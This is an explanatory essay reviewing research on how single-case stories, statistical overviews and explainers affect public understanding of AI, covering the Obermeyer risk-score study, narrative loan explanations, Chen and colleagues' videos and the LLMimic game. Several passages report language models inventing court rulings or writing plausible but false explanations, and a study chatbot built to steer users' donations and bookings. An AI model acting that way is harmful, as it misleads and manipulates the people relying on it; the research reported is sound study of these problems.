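A vivid story about one failure can lead readers to a different conclusion than the failure rate would. In an invented example, a hospital tries out an AI tool that looks for fractures on X-rays. Over a year, the tool misses 200 of 10,000 fractures (2%), while radiologists reading the same X-rays without it miss 400 (4%). A newspaper tells the story of Ella, aged seven, who spent three weeks in pain because the tool missed her broken wrist. The article gives both percentages near the end. A reader who judges by Ella's case will want the hospital to drop the tool, although that would double the number of missed fractures.

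So far it looks as if readers should ignore Ella and go by the rate. But suppose the hospital also publishes separate figures for adults and children:

| | Fractures | Tool misses | Radiologists miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 360 (4%) |
| Children | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 40 (4%) |
| All patients | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) |

The breakdown shows that Ella's case reflects a real fault, which the overall rate hides. The hospital would do best to use the tool for adults and radiologists for children, and would then miss only 130 fractures. A reader could not work this out from the story or the overall rate. The story might prompt someone to ask whether the tool is worse for children, but they would need the breakdown to find out.

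### Blame, and the difference between persuading and informing

The choice between a single case and a broad overview can also affect whom people hold responsible for a problem. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished "episodic" news, which shows particular people and events, from "thematic" news, which sets an issue in its wider context. These correspond roughly to single-case stories and broad overviews. Iyengar showed people television news in which he had varied one report, then asked them who was responsible for causing the problem and for solving it. Viewers of episodic reports on poverty tended to hold poor people themselves responsible, while viewers of thematic reports were more likely to name the government or the state of the economy.

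The pattern did not hold for every subject. Viewers blamed society for unemployment whichever kind of report they saw, and their answers about poverty also depended on which poor person the report showed. In 2008, Kimberly Gross tested the same distinction with newspaper columns that argued against mandatory minimum prison sentences. The column about one prisoner stirred stronger emotions in readers, but the thematic column was more persuasive.

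By analogy, a story about a man whom police arrested after face-recognition software misidentified him might lead readers to blame the officer, while an overview of such arrests might turn their attention to the law. Neither Iyengar nor Gross studied AI, however, and readers of AI stories can also blame the software, which has no equivalent in reports on poverty. Attributing blame is also different from understanding. Whether poverty is mainly the fault of individuals or of society depends partly on a person's values, but how close a match the police required and whether anyone checked it are factual questions. A reader could shift blame from the officer to "the system" without learning the answer to either.

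Much of the research that compares stories with statistics measures persuasion rather than understanding. A 2015 meta-analysis of health messages by Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on people's beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on their intentions. A 2020 meta-analysis by Freling and colleagues found that statistics were more persuasive when people had little emotional involvement in the issue, and anecdotes were more persuasive when they had a lot, for example because of a severe threat to their own health. By this reasoning, a story about an AI system that decides on the reader's own medical treatment should be more persuasive than a story about one that sorts parcels.

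A persuasive message can produce sensible behaviour without understanding. Suppose Priya reads that a judge fined a lawyer for citing court rulings that a chatbot had invented. She sensibly decides to check every citation, but she wrongly believes the chatbot looked the rulings up in a faulty database. When a company advertises a chatbot with an updated database, she stops checking. A researcher who asked about her intentions on the day she read the story would have counted the story as a success.

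### Overviews with two sides

A broad overview can include what a single case leaves out, such as how often a tool fails, for whom, and compared with what alternative. It can also report where experts disagree. Journalists often do this by quoting one expert on each side, but those two then become exemplars themselves, and readers may judge overall expert opinion from them.

Derek Koehler tested this in experiments published in 2016. All participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read comments from two experts who disagreed with each other. These participants thought there was less agreement among the experts overall, and they distinguished less clearly between issues with and without a strong consensus. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues where nearly all of them agreed. As with the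 failing farms, readers had the correct figures but still gave too much weight to the cases.

An overview of AI is especially prone to this false balance because it mixes settled and unsettled questions. Suppose 47 of 50 specialists agree that an ordinary chatbot's weights stay fixed while people talk to it, but the same 50 split 26 to 24 on whether AI will replace most office work within ten years. If the author quotes one specialist on each side of both questions, the two will look equally open. Koehler's results suggest that printing the counts would not fully correct this. Based on the farm experiment, quoting experts roughly in proportion to how many hold each view might help, though readers may respond differently to experts' opinions than to farms.

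The opposite mistake is to present only one side of a real disagreement. Experts disagree about how fast AI will spread and how much harm it will do, so an overview that gave a single forecast would be simpler but less accurate. An author therefore has to find out how opinion divides on each question before deciding how many people to quote, which takes more work than finding two people who disagree.

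### A risk score told backwards

A story can also get causes wrong. A well-known case of racial bias in American health care shows how, because readers can compare the original research with several short versions of it.

US health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. They can't afford this for everyone, so they use software to decide who needs it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year to predict the cost of their care, then turned the prediction into a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those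 above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

The fault was using cost as a measure of need. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The software predicted lower costs for these Black patients and gave them lower scores, so they were less likely to get into the programme.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to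 46.5%.

The statement that less money went on Black patients means that less was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. Black patients' care in this hospital cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for white patients, but they were also considerably sicker, with 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. That works out to about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients, though the comparison is crude because some conditions are far more expensive than others.

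The FrameWorks Institute, a US think tank, includes a short version of the case in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners and other communicators. The guide does not name the study but describes the same use of past spending and the same exclusion of Black patients from extra care. However, it reverses the relationship between spending and the risk score: "Lower spending equals higher risk, and that means getting denied treatment."

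| | In the study | In the FrameWorks version |
|---|---|---|
| Low past spending leads to | a low risk score | a high risk score |
| A high risk score leads to | extra help | denial of care |
| Black patients end up with | too little extra help | too little extra help |

The two mistakes cancel each other out, so the story reaches the right conclusion. Both mistakes also appear in the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement. Its longer version of the story, written for focus groups in 2023, states that "higher spending equals lower future risk" and that Black patients are often categorised as high-risk and disqualified from extra care.

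A question about a new case would expose the difference. Sam and Paul are equally ill. Sam could rarely get to a doctor last year, and his care cost $1,000, while Paul's cost $9,000. Which of them gets the higher risk score? Someone who had learned from the FrameWorks version would say Sam, but the software would give the higher score to Paul. Asking only which man is more likely to get the extra nurse would not expose the difference, because both versions would lead to the right answer, Paul.

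The mistake also affects what people would do about the problem. A reader of the FrameWorks version might demand that hospitals stop turning away patients with high scores, but hospitals already give those patients priority. The fix was to change what the software predicts. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and then worked with the researchers. Together they reduced the bias by 86% on one measure by combining predicted cost with predicted health.

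The story still did part of what FrameWorks wanted. FrameWorks researchers used it, along with stories about policing and child welfare, in six group discussions with 36 people. They report that participants moved away from talking about AI as a threat to humanity's existence and agreed that AI should not cause harm. Someone who had the mechanism backwards could sincerely say the same things. That person could also correctly agree with the statement "Biased AI processes can cause harm to racial and ethnic minorities", which FrameWorks used in its separate survey experiments. Recognising an injustice is a gain in knowledge, but here it came with a false account of how the injustice happened.

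The case can be described briefly and still correctly. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Stoyanovich and Wood's reader for university students, reprints a 2020 *Nature* article in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain it in three sentences. They write that the software underestimates Black patients' needs because it uses costs as a stand-in for needs, and those costs have been lower because racism has impeded access to treatment. They add that the patients are not healthier, which prevents the obvious misreading. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* is even more exact, because it compares white patients with "equally sick" patients from racial minorities. The FrameWorks passage is longer than either, so lack of space doesn't explain its error.

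### Stories about a single prediction

Some researchers use narratives to explain one decision by an AI system to the person it affects. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives the example of a refused loan. The applicant learns from the explanation that the length of the loan counted most against them, because they had asked for 48 months when approved applicants had asked for about 18 on average.

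A language model writes such explanations from the output of another method, often SHAP, which calculates how far each piece of information about the applicant pushed the prediction up or down. The results usually appear as a chart, which most applicants would struggle to read. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) tested whether a story works better. They asked 68 people without specialist training about creditworthiness decisions. Each person answered every type of question twice, about different applicants, once with a story written by GPT-4 and once with a chart.

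| Task | Correct with a story | Correct with a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the decision | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two facts about the applicant | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the story or chart | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The difference on the third task is small enough to be due to chance. The prediction task is the best test of people's mental models, and people did 16 points better on it with the stories. When asked what credit decision they would make themselves, 44.1% agreed with the model with either format. But the stories were compared with a technical chart, not with plain prose that told no story, so the gain may have come simply from putting numbers into words.

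The sample story that Martens and colleagues print for a rejected applicant also mistakenly describes him as living in his own house when, according to the data, he rents. In a separate survey of 66 people, respondents found such stories convincing 93% of the time. They had a list of the applicant's or student's details to check the stories against, but they may have found them convincing without checking. Five data scientists in another of the surveys objected that the stories made assumptions that might be incorrect.

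Later models still make such mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models write explanations for people whom a system had refused credit, a promotion or a place at law school, or had assigned to remedial classes. The models made plausible but false statements. Particular values in the data triggered these errors, so some social groups received more of them than others. A more faithful model removed that disparity. The study checked the explanations against the data but did not test readers, so it can't show how many people would have believed the errors.

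A narrative can mislead even when every number in it is right. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) argue for connected stories in place of lists. Their example is a 22-year-old who wants to borrow 3,632 euros. The size of the loan pushes the prediction towards bad risk by 0.13. Her age, renting, the purpose of the loan and her sex push it the other way by 0.12, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, together outweighing the effect of the amount. The story presents these effects as a sequence in which the model "starts by looking at" the amount, then her age pulls the assessment back, and her renting softens the concern further.

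This is easier to follow than a list, but the sequence is invented. A SHAP value is an average over all possible combinations of the inputs, so it contains no information about what the model considered first. Cedro and Martens propose seven automatic scores for how story-like an explanation is. One measures how much less predictable the text becomes when its sentences are shuffled. An invented sequence could score well on this, because the score depends on the text's coherence and not on how the model works.

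People may also rely too much on these explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the relevant facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. The explanations did not make decisions detectably more accurate. People who read the neutral ones followed the AI more often than those who read no explanation, and a further analysis suggested that much of this extra reliance came when the AI was wrong.

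That result is compatible with the earlier one because the two experiments measured different things. Martens and colleagues tested whether people could say what led a model to its decision, while Marusich and colleagues tested whether they could tell when a prediction was wrong. A clear account of the reasons for a prediction may not help people spot errors much if the reasons sound sensible whether the prediction is right or wrong.

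Journalism differs from automatic explanations of individual decisions. A journalist chooses one case from many, often because it is unusual, and writes about people and events over time for readers who mostly have no decision to make about it. An automatic explanation covers whichever applicant comes next, and may describe no event except the prediction. Exemplification, in which readers judge how common something is from one example, is a smaller danger with these explanations because the applicant only wants to know about one decision. Both formats can give a wrong account of the mechanism, and an applicant who acts on one may waste months improving the wrong thing.

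None of these experiments compared how accurately people understood the same AI system after a single-case story, a broad overview or an explainer. The FrameWorks survey experiments came close in one respect, since their short messages included a list of everyday uses of AI and an account of how people build and run it, but no message told the story of a single case. The health-care risk score would suit a full comparison. Researchers could write all three versions with the same facts about costs, scores and extra help, and ask readers a week later whether Sam or Paul gets the higher score.

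## Experiments on explainers of how AI works

The best evidence that a few hundred words can teach people how something works comes from research on climate change. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark (2016) first asked 270 people in San Diego, mostly park visitors, to explain global warming. While 80% accepted that it is happening, only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat in the atmosphere, and nobody correctly described how the gases do it. About 74% wrongly named damage to the ozone layer as a major cause.

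### Four hundred words on the greenhouse effect

They were missing the mechanism by which greenhouse gases warm the Earth. Much of the sun's energy reaches the Earth as visible light, which the Earth absorbs and gives off again as infrared light. Greenhouse gases let visible light through but absorb infrared, so the energy takes longer to escape into space. When people add more of these gases, the energy escapes even more slowly and the Earth gets warmer.

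Ranney and Clark explained this mechanism in a 400-word text that took participants less than two minutes to read. Participants wrote their own explanations before and after reading it, and the researchers scored them. In a later experiment, high-school students had three 15-minute lessons on the same mechanism, along with statistics, which were about climate change for one group and unrelated subjects for the other. The table gives average scores as percentages of full marks.

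| Participants | Before | First test afterwards | Delayed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley psychology students, 400-word text | 42% | 72% (immediately) | 70% (about 4 days) |
| Online workers, 400-word text | 21% | 53% (immediately) | 43% (about 5 days) |
| High-school students, lessons with climate statistics | 2% | 30% (3 days) | about 22% (34 days) |
| High-school students, lessons with unrelated statistics | 2% | 25% (3 days) | about 9% (34 days) |

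The Berkeley students kept nearly everything they had gained for at least four days. The high-school students had forgotten a good deal after five weeks, but those who had seen the climate statistics remembered far more of the mechanism. Ranney and Clark think the statistics helped students remember the explanation. The size of that advantage is uncertain because there were only 63 students, from three chemistry classes.

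Acceptance of global warming also rose, though by much less. Among the online workers, for example, it went from 6.3 to 6.6 on a 1-to-9 scale, and was still 6.6 at the delayed test. Conservatives' acceptance rose about as much as liberals', although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 38 people.

A list of facts can change minds just as well as an explanation. In another of the experiments, 38 online workers guessed seven climate statistics and then saw the true values, with no explanation of the mechanism. Their acceptance of global warming rose from 6.4 to 6.8, but they felt that they knew less afterwards. Facts can also lower acceptance. When Ranney and Clark gave students two true but misleading statistics, acceptance fell from 6.5 to 6.2. Campaigners use such statistics too, such as the fact that the Earth cooled slightly between 1940 and 1975.

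A mechanistic explanation helps people work out what facts mean. For example, someone who understands the greenhouse effect can work out that repairing the ozone layer wouldn't stop global warming, because the gases that trap heat by absorbing infrared would still be there. A reader who knows only that carbon dioxide and temperatures have both risen couldn't tell. Ranney and Clark describe this kind of knowledge as a tie-breaker for people who hear conflicting claims. They expect it to withstand misleading statistics, but they did not test this by giving the same people both the explanation and the statistics.

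Most of these experiments tested the same people before and after reading, without a control group that read something else. This is a problem mainly for the acceptance scores, because participants could guess what the researchers hoped for. The knowledge scores are less affected, since people are unlikely to have learned about infrared light in those two minutes from anywhere but the text. *Addressing Global Warming Denialism* (Rotman, Weber and Perkins, 2020) reports three further experiments that support the link between understanding the greenhouse effect and believing in global warming.

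The finding that a short text can teach a mechanism probably carries over to AI, since most people start with just as little knowledge of how a chatbot writes. But the greenhouse effect is unusually easy to summarise. Ranney and Clark do it in 35 words, and they note that evolution or vaccines would need many more. The loop in which a language model writes would also fit in 35 words, but a reader would still need to know that models are rewarded for guessing to understand why they invent court cases. Acceptance of climate change also has no good equivalent for AI. Climatologists agree that people are warming the planet, whereas AI specialists disagree about where the technology is heading, so an explainer that moved everyone towards one view of its future would not necessarily have informed them.

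### Machines, tools and companions

The most careful test of explainers about language models so far is *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, by Allison Chen and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without a background in computer science to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were each under five minutes long, had the same narrator and similar animations, and explained that language models learn from enormous amounts of text. They differed in one main section and the wording around it.

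The "machine" video explains how a language model works. Its narrator reads the start of a sentence about a favourite summer activity and asks what might come next, then describes how the model uses clues from the context, assigns a probability to every word it could add, and picks one of the most probable, such as "beach" or "mountains". The "tool" video lists uses for chatbots and gives tips on wording requests. The "companion" video compares talking to a language model with talking to a close friend who truly cares about you.

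Afterwards, participants rated how capable language models are of 40 things, including remembering, having intentions and feeling tired. The ratings ran from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable).

| Average rating | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
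| Bodily capacities, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but not more bodily ones. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it said. But trust in the models' output was lowest after the companion video, at 4.31, and highest after the tool video, at 4.77.

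The machine video did not lower ratings of mental capacities compared with watching no video. Ratings of emotions and bodily feelings had little room to fall. Ratings of cognitive capacities could have fallen much further, but lower would not always have been more accurate. For example, someone who understood the video should have given "doing computations" a high rating. The 40 ratings measure how much of a mind people see in a chatbot, and only some of them have a clearly right answer.

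Viewers of the machine video did feel more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48, again out of 7). If AI appeals to people because it seems magical, as Tully, Longoni and Appel suggest, the video should have made viewers less positive. But their finding was about knowledge people already had, and this video was a friendly introduction that didn't cover false answers or lost jobs. A different explanation of the same mechanism might have left viewers less enthusiastic.

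Chen and colleagues also wrote four multiple-choice questions to check whether the machine video had taught its content. One was about how language models generate text, and its wrong answers were that they copy, use search engines or follow strict rules. It is very similar to the Searchlight question that only 28% of Americans answered correctly. Only people who had watched the machine video got these questions, so their scores can't be compared with those of people who hadn't.

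Questions about new cases would have been even more informative. For example, participants could have predicted whether two people who type the same question into the same chatbot would get identical replies. Someone who pictures a database should expect the same answer twice, while someone who has followed the machine video should expect the wording to vary, since the model picks from several probable words at each step.

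The video's narrator describes training on text but leaves out the later training on instructions and human ratings, as well as the tools that many products add. Viewers could therefore think that a chatbot "only predicts the next word".

### Whether the videos changed how people used answers

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a practical task. The companion video had the same effect on beliefs as before. For the task, all participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an imaginary language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies in advance. Half were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply gave the time food takes to get from the mouth to the stomach as about 7 seconds, then included a passing remark that food stays in the oesophagus for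 around 30 seconds.

People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and this hardly varied with the video they had watched. They were more careful when a reply contradicted itself, and viewers of the machine video were the most careful:

| Gave the same answer as Theta | All participants | Machine video |
|---|---|---|
| When the reply was consistent | 85% | 87% |
| When the reply contradicted itself | 62% | 57% |

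A five-minute explanation of how a model writes may help people notice when its reply doesn't make sense. One possible reason is that they stop assuming there is a person behind the text who means something by it, but the experiment did not test the cause.

Noticing a contradiction did not help people answer correctly. They were right about 45% of the time whether or not the reply contradicted itself, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had made contradictory replies right as often as wrong, so doubting them could improve people's scores only if they also knew the answer. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error. Replies that are wrong but consistent are a more serious problem, and nothing in the results suggests that the machine video protected people against them. When Theta was wrong, participants got only 25% of the questions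 right.

Using Theta also changed some people's beliefs. Among those who had seen the companion or tool video, people who used Theta before rating the models' abilities gave lower cognitive ratings than people who rated them first. After the companion video, for instance, the average was 5.41 for those who used Theta first and 5.83 for those who rated first. A few minutes with an unreliable chatbot reversed part of the video's effect, though most chatbots contradict themselves far less often than Theta did.

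### Playing the model, and other lessons

Chen and colleagues measured beliefs and behaviour but not whether people felt more knowledgeable about AI in general. Much of the research on AI literacy measures that feeling but not beliefs or behaviour. *Empowering Adults with AI Literacy* (Cao, Lee and Peng, 2025) used short videos to teach adults about AI and to turn fear of it into critical thinking. It assessed the result only by asking people to rate their own AI literacy, according to *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

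Fan and colleagues built an online game called LLMimic to see whether a lesson would change what people do. The player acts as a language model in training, first predicting missing words, then imitating example answers to questions, and finally choosing which of two acceptable replies would earn the higher reward. A wrong choice visibly raises the player's "loss", the number that training is meant to reduce. The game covers the later stages of training that Chen's machine video omits.

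In December 2025, Fan and colleagues had 274 American adults either play the game or watch an 11-minute history of AI, a control similar to one Cao and colleagues had used. Players rated their own AI literacy higher, averaging 55 out of 70 against 51. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that tried to influence them. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no stated purpose, and a third helped to book a hotel while promoting certain choices as "featured".

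Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the control group. For example, if 50% of the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of players would have been. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the true effect could be much smaller.

It is also unclear why players resisted the chatbots. The game taught them about manipulation as well as how models are trained. Players wrote persuasive messages about losing weight and saw how models use emotional appeals. Practice at spotting those tactics may have made them more resistant, in which case a game about salesmen might have worked as well. The control group passively watched a video from 2020, before ChatGPT. The groups therefore differed in both content and medium, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

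Players were also less likely to give to charity, so resisting persuasion is not always a good outcome. Among people who did pay, players gave more to the charity than the control group did (about $72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61), which Fan and colleagues interpret as a sign of better judgement. But this comparison leaves out everyone who refused to pay. Because the game affected who refused, the people who remained in the two groups may have differed before the experiment.

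For school students, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a change in habits. After attending a workshop on AI, students used a language model in a science task, as did a control group. The researchers suggested prompts, some of which were too vague to get a useful answer. Among students who used a vague prompt, those from the workshop asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the control group. The workshop students were also less likely to accept the suggested prompts in general. Asking follow-up questions is useful for anyone who uses a chatbot, but students can learn to do it without understanding how the model works.

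The effect of a workshop is much harder to judge without a control group. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) describes one-off workshops at three schools, where 205 students completed a questionnaire before the workshop and 163 completed one afterwards. Students rated their own knowledge. Even a large rise in these ratings could have come from the workshop, from some of the less interested students not completing the second questionnaire, or from students reporting what they thought they were supposed to have learned.

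### Reading, watching, clicking and asking

The few experiments that keep the content roughly the same across media suggest that the medium affects learning less than producers often assume. A game or an animation costs far more to make than a page of text, though it may still be worth the money if people learn more from it.

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, tested four interactive web pages that Google researchers had made about AI. On one, readers change how a dataset categorizes things and see how this alters what the AI does. About 600 American adults took part. Some used an interactive page, some read the same explanation as a static PDF, and some got nothing. Before and afterwards, all participants had to identify the problem and choose a remedy in situations based on real incidents, such as a recruiting tool that marks down women.

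On the page about datasets, average scores rose from 53% to 67% in the interactive group and from 46% to 58% in the group with no tutorial. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from practice or from easier questions in the second test. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted for people's first scores and combined all four topics, they found no statistically significant difference between the interactive pages, the PDFs and no tutorial.

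They nevertheless conclude that the interactive pages were effective, partly because people seemed to transfer what they had learned to other topics. They inferred this mainly from people doing about as well on topics they hadn't studied as on their own. This is a poor criterion, because a tutorial that taught nothing could produce the same pattern. People who used the interactive page on language models scored almost identically on that topic and the others, although all three groups had got worse at some of the questions about language models. In a more favourable analysis, which compared people with equal scores on their own topic, those with no tutorial did worse on the other topics than those who had used an interactive page. The interactive group also had an advantage in self-rated literacy, but PDF readers did not differ detectably from it on either measure, so even if the tutorials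 helped, the interactivity may have added little.

People who used the interactive page on language models rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards (3.77 out of 5, up from 3.56), but their answers did not improve correspondingly.

Letting people ask questions is another way to involve them. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 83 people videos of car journeys, including some crashes and near-crashes, and told them that the car was driving itself. Participants got no explanation, a written explanation, answers to their own questions, or a written explanation followed by answers. The last group understood the car's decisions better than the groups that got nothing or only answers. People who start with a blank chat box may not know what to ask. But the study did not report that the last group understood more than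 people who got only the written explanation, so the text may account for most of the benefit.

The cars in those videos had human drivers, and the footage came from a study of ordinary American motorists. One of the accompanying descriptions mentions a driver who took her eyes off the road to search the glove compartment. The result is useful for deciding how to present an explanation, but because no AI was driving, it can't show that participants understood a real self-driving system better.

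Research comparing video and text comes mostly from politics. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared political videos with written versions of the same messages. People found the videos more believable but only slightly more persuasive. If people are also more likely to believe that videos about AI show real events, an error in a video could do more harm than the same error in text. For example, a staged clip of a robot making plans could give viewers a false impression of what robots do, even if it doesn't change their views on robot policy.

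*Let's Get Reel* (2026) reports an experiment on foreign policy that compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with AI-generated images, and a short text. The video stirred people's emotions and shifted their policy preferences about as much as the plain long text did, and slightly less than the long text with images. All three had larger effects than the short text, so the extra detail seems to have mattered more than the video format.

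Neither of these experiments measured understanding. Video could still explain a process better, because an animation can show words being added to a sentence one at a time. The climate research hints that both media can work. Ranney and Clark describe a German test in which a four-minute video based on their text tripled viewers' knowledge of the mechanism. But the video and the text had different audiences, so this doesn't show which one teaches more.

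### Naming the mistake

Most explainers present the correct account and leave readers to notice that it conflicts with what they believed before. A refutation text does this for them. As *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) describes the format, the author states the misconception, says that it is wrong, and then gives the correct account with evidence. A refutation of the database theory of chatbots might read like this:

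> A chatbot writes its reply piece by piece, using a language model to work out which words are likely to come next. Many people think it looks up its answers in a database instead. Some chatbots search the web first, but they still write the reply this way, so they can misreport a page they have just found.

Without its first two sentences, this would be an ordinary explainer. A reader who believes the model uses a database could finish that version and conclude that the model predicts words by looking them up, because the third and fourth sentences don't rule this out as plainly as "It doesn't" does.

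Research on other subjects supports spelling out the conflict between a misconception and the facts. *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* (Zaske, 2024) reports an experiment with 152 college students who had been exposed to misinformation. Those who read an article with only the facts kept more misconceptions than those who read a refutation. In a separate experiment, refutations still worked better two weeks later. Reviews of the research, including *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024), support the general claim that well-designed refutations often do better than ordinary expository texts.

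Refutations don't work for everyone. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* points out that a refutation gives every reader the same argument, whatever their reason for holding the belief, and often fails to produce lasting change in people strongly committed to it. Strong commitment may be less of a problem for AI, since few people are strongly committed to the idea that chatbots use a database. Giving everyone the same argument seems more likely to be a problem. One person may think chatbots use a database because ordinary computer programs look things up, and another because their chatbot shows links to websites. The example above addresses the second reason better than the first.

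The narrator of Chen's machine video explains that earlier chatbots followed strict rules, while current ones have learned from text. This counters the belief, held by about a fifth of Searchlight's respondents, that a chatbot follows a script of prewritten responses. The narrator never mentions the database theory, which more respondents held.

### Design features with and without support

An author planning an explainer about chatbots can get some guidance from these experiments, though much of it comes from other subjects.

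| Design feature | Closest evidence | Result | Longest delay before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of the mechanism | Climate change | Much better explanations | 34 days |
| Steps of the mechanism | Language models | More doubt about replies that contradict themselves | Same session |
| A few relevant statistics with the mechanism | Climate change | Better memory of the mechanism | 34 days |
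| Stating and rejecting the misconception | Other scientific subjects | Fewer misconceptions | Two weeks |
| Interactive parts | AI ethics and language models | No detectable gain over a PDF | Same session |
| Video in place of text | Politics | Little extra persuasion; understanding not measured | Not a test of memory |

Including the steps of the mechanism has the strongest support, because research on both climate change and AI backs it. Stating the misconception takes only a sentence or two, so it is worth doing even though no one has yet tested it on beliefs about chatbots. One reason to avoid comparing a chatbot to a caring friend is that viewers of the companion video extended the comparison to abilities the narrator had not mentioned.

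There is much less evidence about which steps an explainer should include. It could cover the prediction loop, the rewards that encourage guessing, or the software that lets a model search the web and run programs. Each would help readers predict different behavior. The loop explains why two replies to the same question differ, and the rewards help to explain why a model states guesses confidently. None of these experiments compared the three, so an author with room for only one has no data to guide the choice.

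The experiments also don't show how long an explainer of AI stays useful. The way carbon dioxide absorbs infrared, which Ranney and Clark explained in 400 words, will not change, but AI products do. A viewer who learned in 2024 that a chatbot predicts the next word now meets products that have search and memory and can work for hours on their own. That viewer might add these abilities to a sound understanding of the model, or might decide that the old explanation no longer applies and go back to believing that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

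## Why people can feel they understand more than they do

An explainer can make people feel better informed without improving their understanding, as seems to have happened with Zhao and colleagues' interactive page on language models. Psychologists studied this kind of gap long before chatbots, mostly with zips, toilets and other household objects.

### Rate, explain, rate again

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener, and then wrote a step-by-step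 explanation of how four of them work. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings.

In two of the original studies, average ratings fell by about 0.49 standard deviations after participants gave explanations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating after explaining was lower than about 69% of the ratings before. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so this isn't just general overconfidence. Warning participants about a test made the drop smaller but did not remove it, according to Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015), a blog post that quotes the original paper.

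The same procedure would work for the question "What happens when you ask a chatbot something?" Suppose Nina, who uses a chatbot every day, gives her understanding 5 out of 7. The experimenter asks her to write down every step from the moment she presses Enter, and to say how each one causes the next. She writes:

> My question goes to the company's computers. The AI works out what I mean, goes through everything it has learned, and writes an answer in its own words.

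Nina now notices that she can't say in what form the system stores what it has learned, or how going through it would produce a new sentence, so she lowers her rating to 3. The experimenter asks why two people who type the same question can get different replies, and Nina doesn't know. Then she reads an expert's account of how the model builds a reply one token at a time. She might now choose 2, because she sees how much she had left out. She might instead go back to 5 because she has just learned what was missing, and that rating could be accurate even though her first 5 was not.

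Nina found the gaps in her account by writing an explanation. Writing one might help less when someone's account is complete but wrong. Bill, who clearly explained the valve theory of thermostats to Kempton, would probably have continued to rate his own understanding highly. So might someone who writes that a chatbot finds the database entry that matches the question and displays it. Researchers need questions with right answers to catch that mistake.

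Nina may have rated her understanding highly at first because she knows how to use a chatbot. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, argue that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. They asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, including a stapler and a desk fan. Half the students saw each device whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for devices with their parts exposed. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for every device except the spray bottle.

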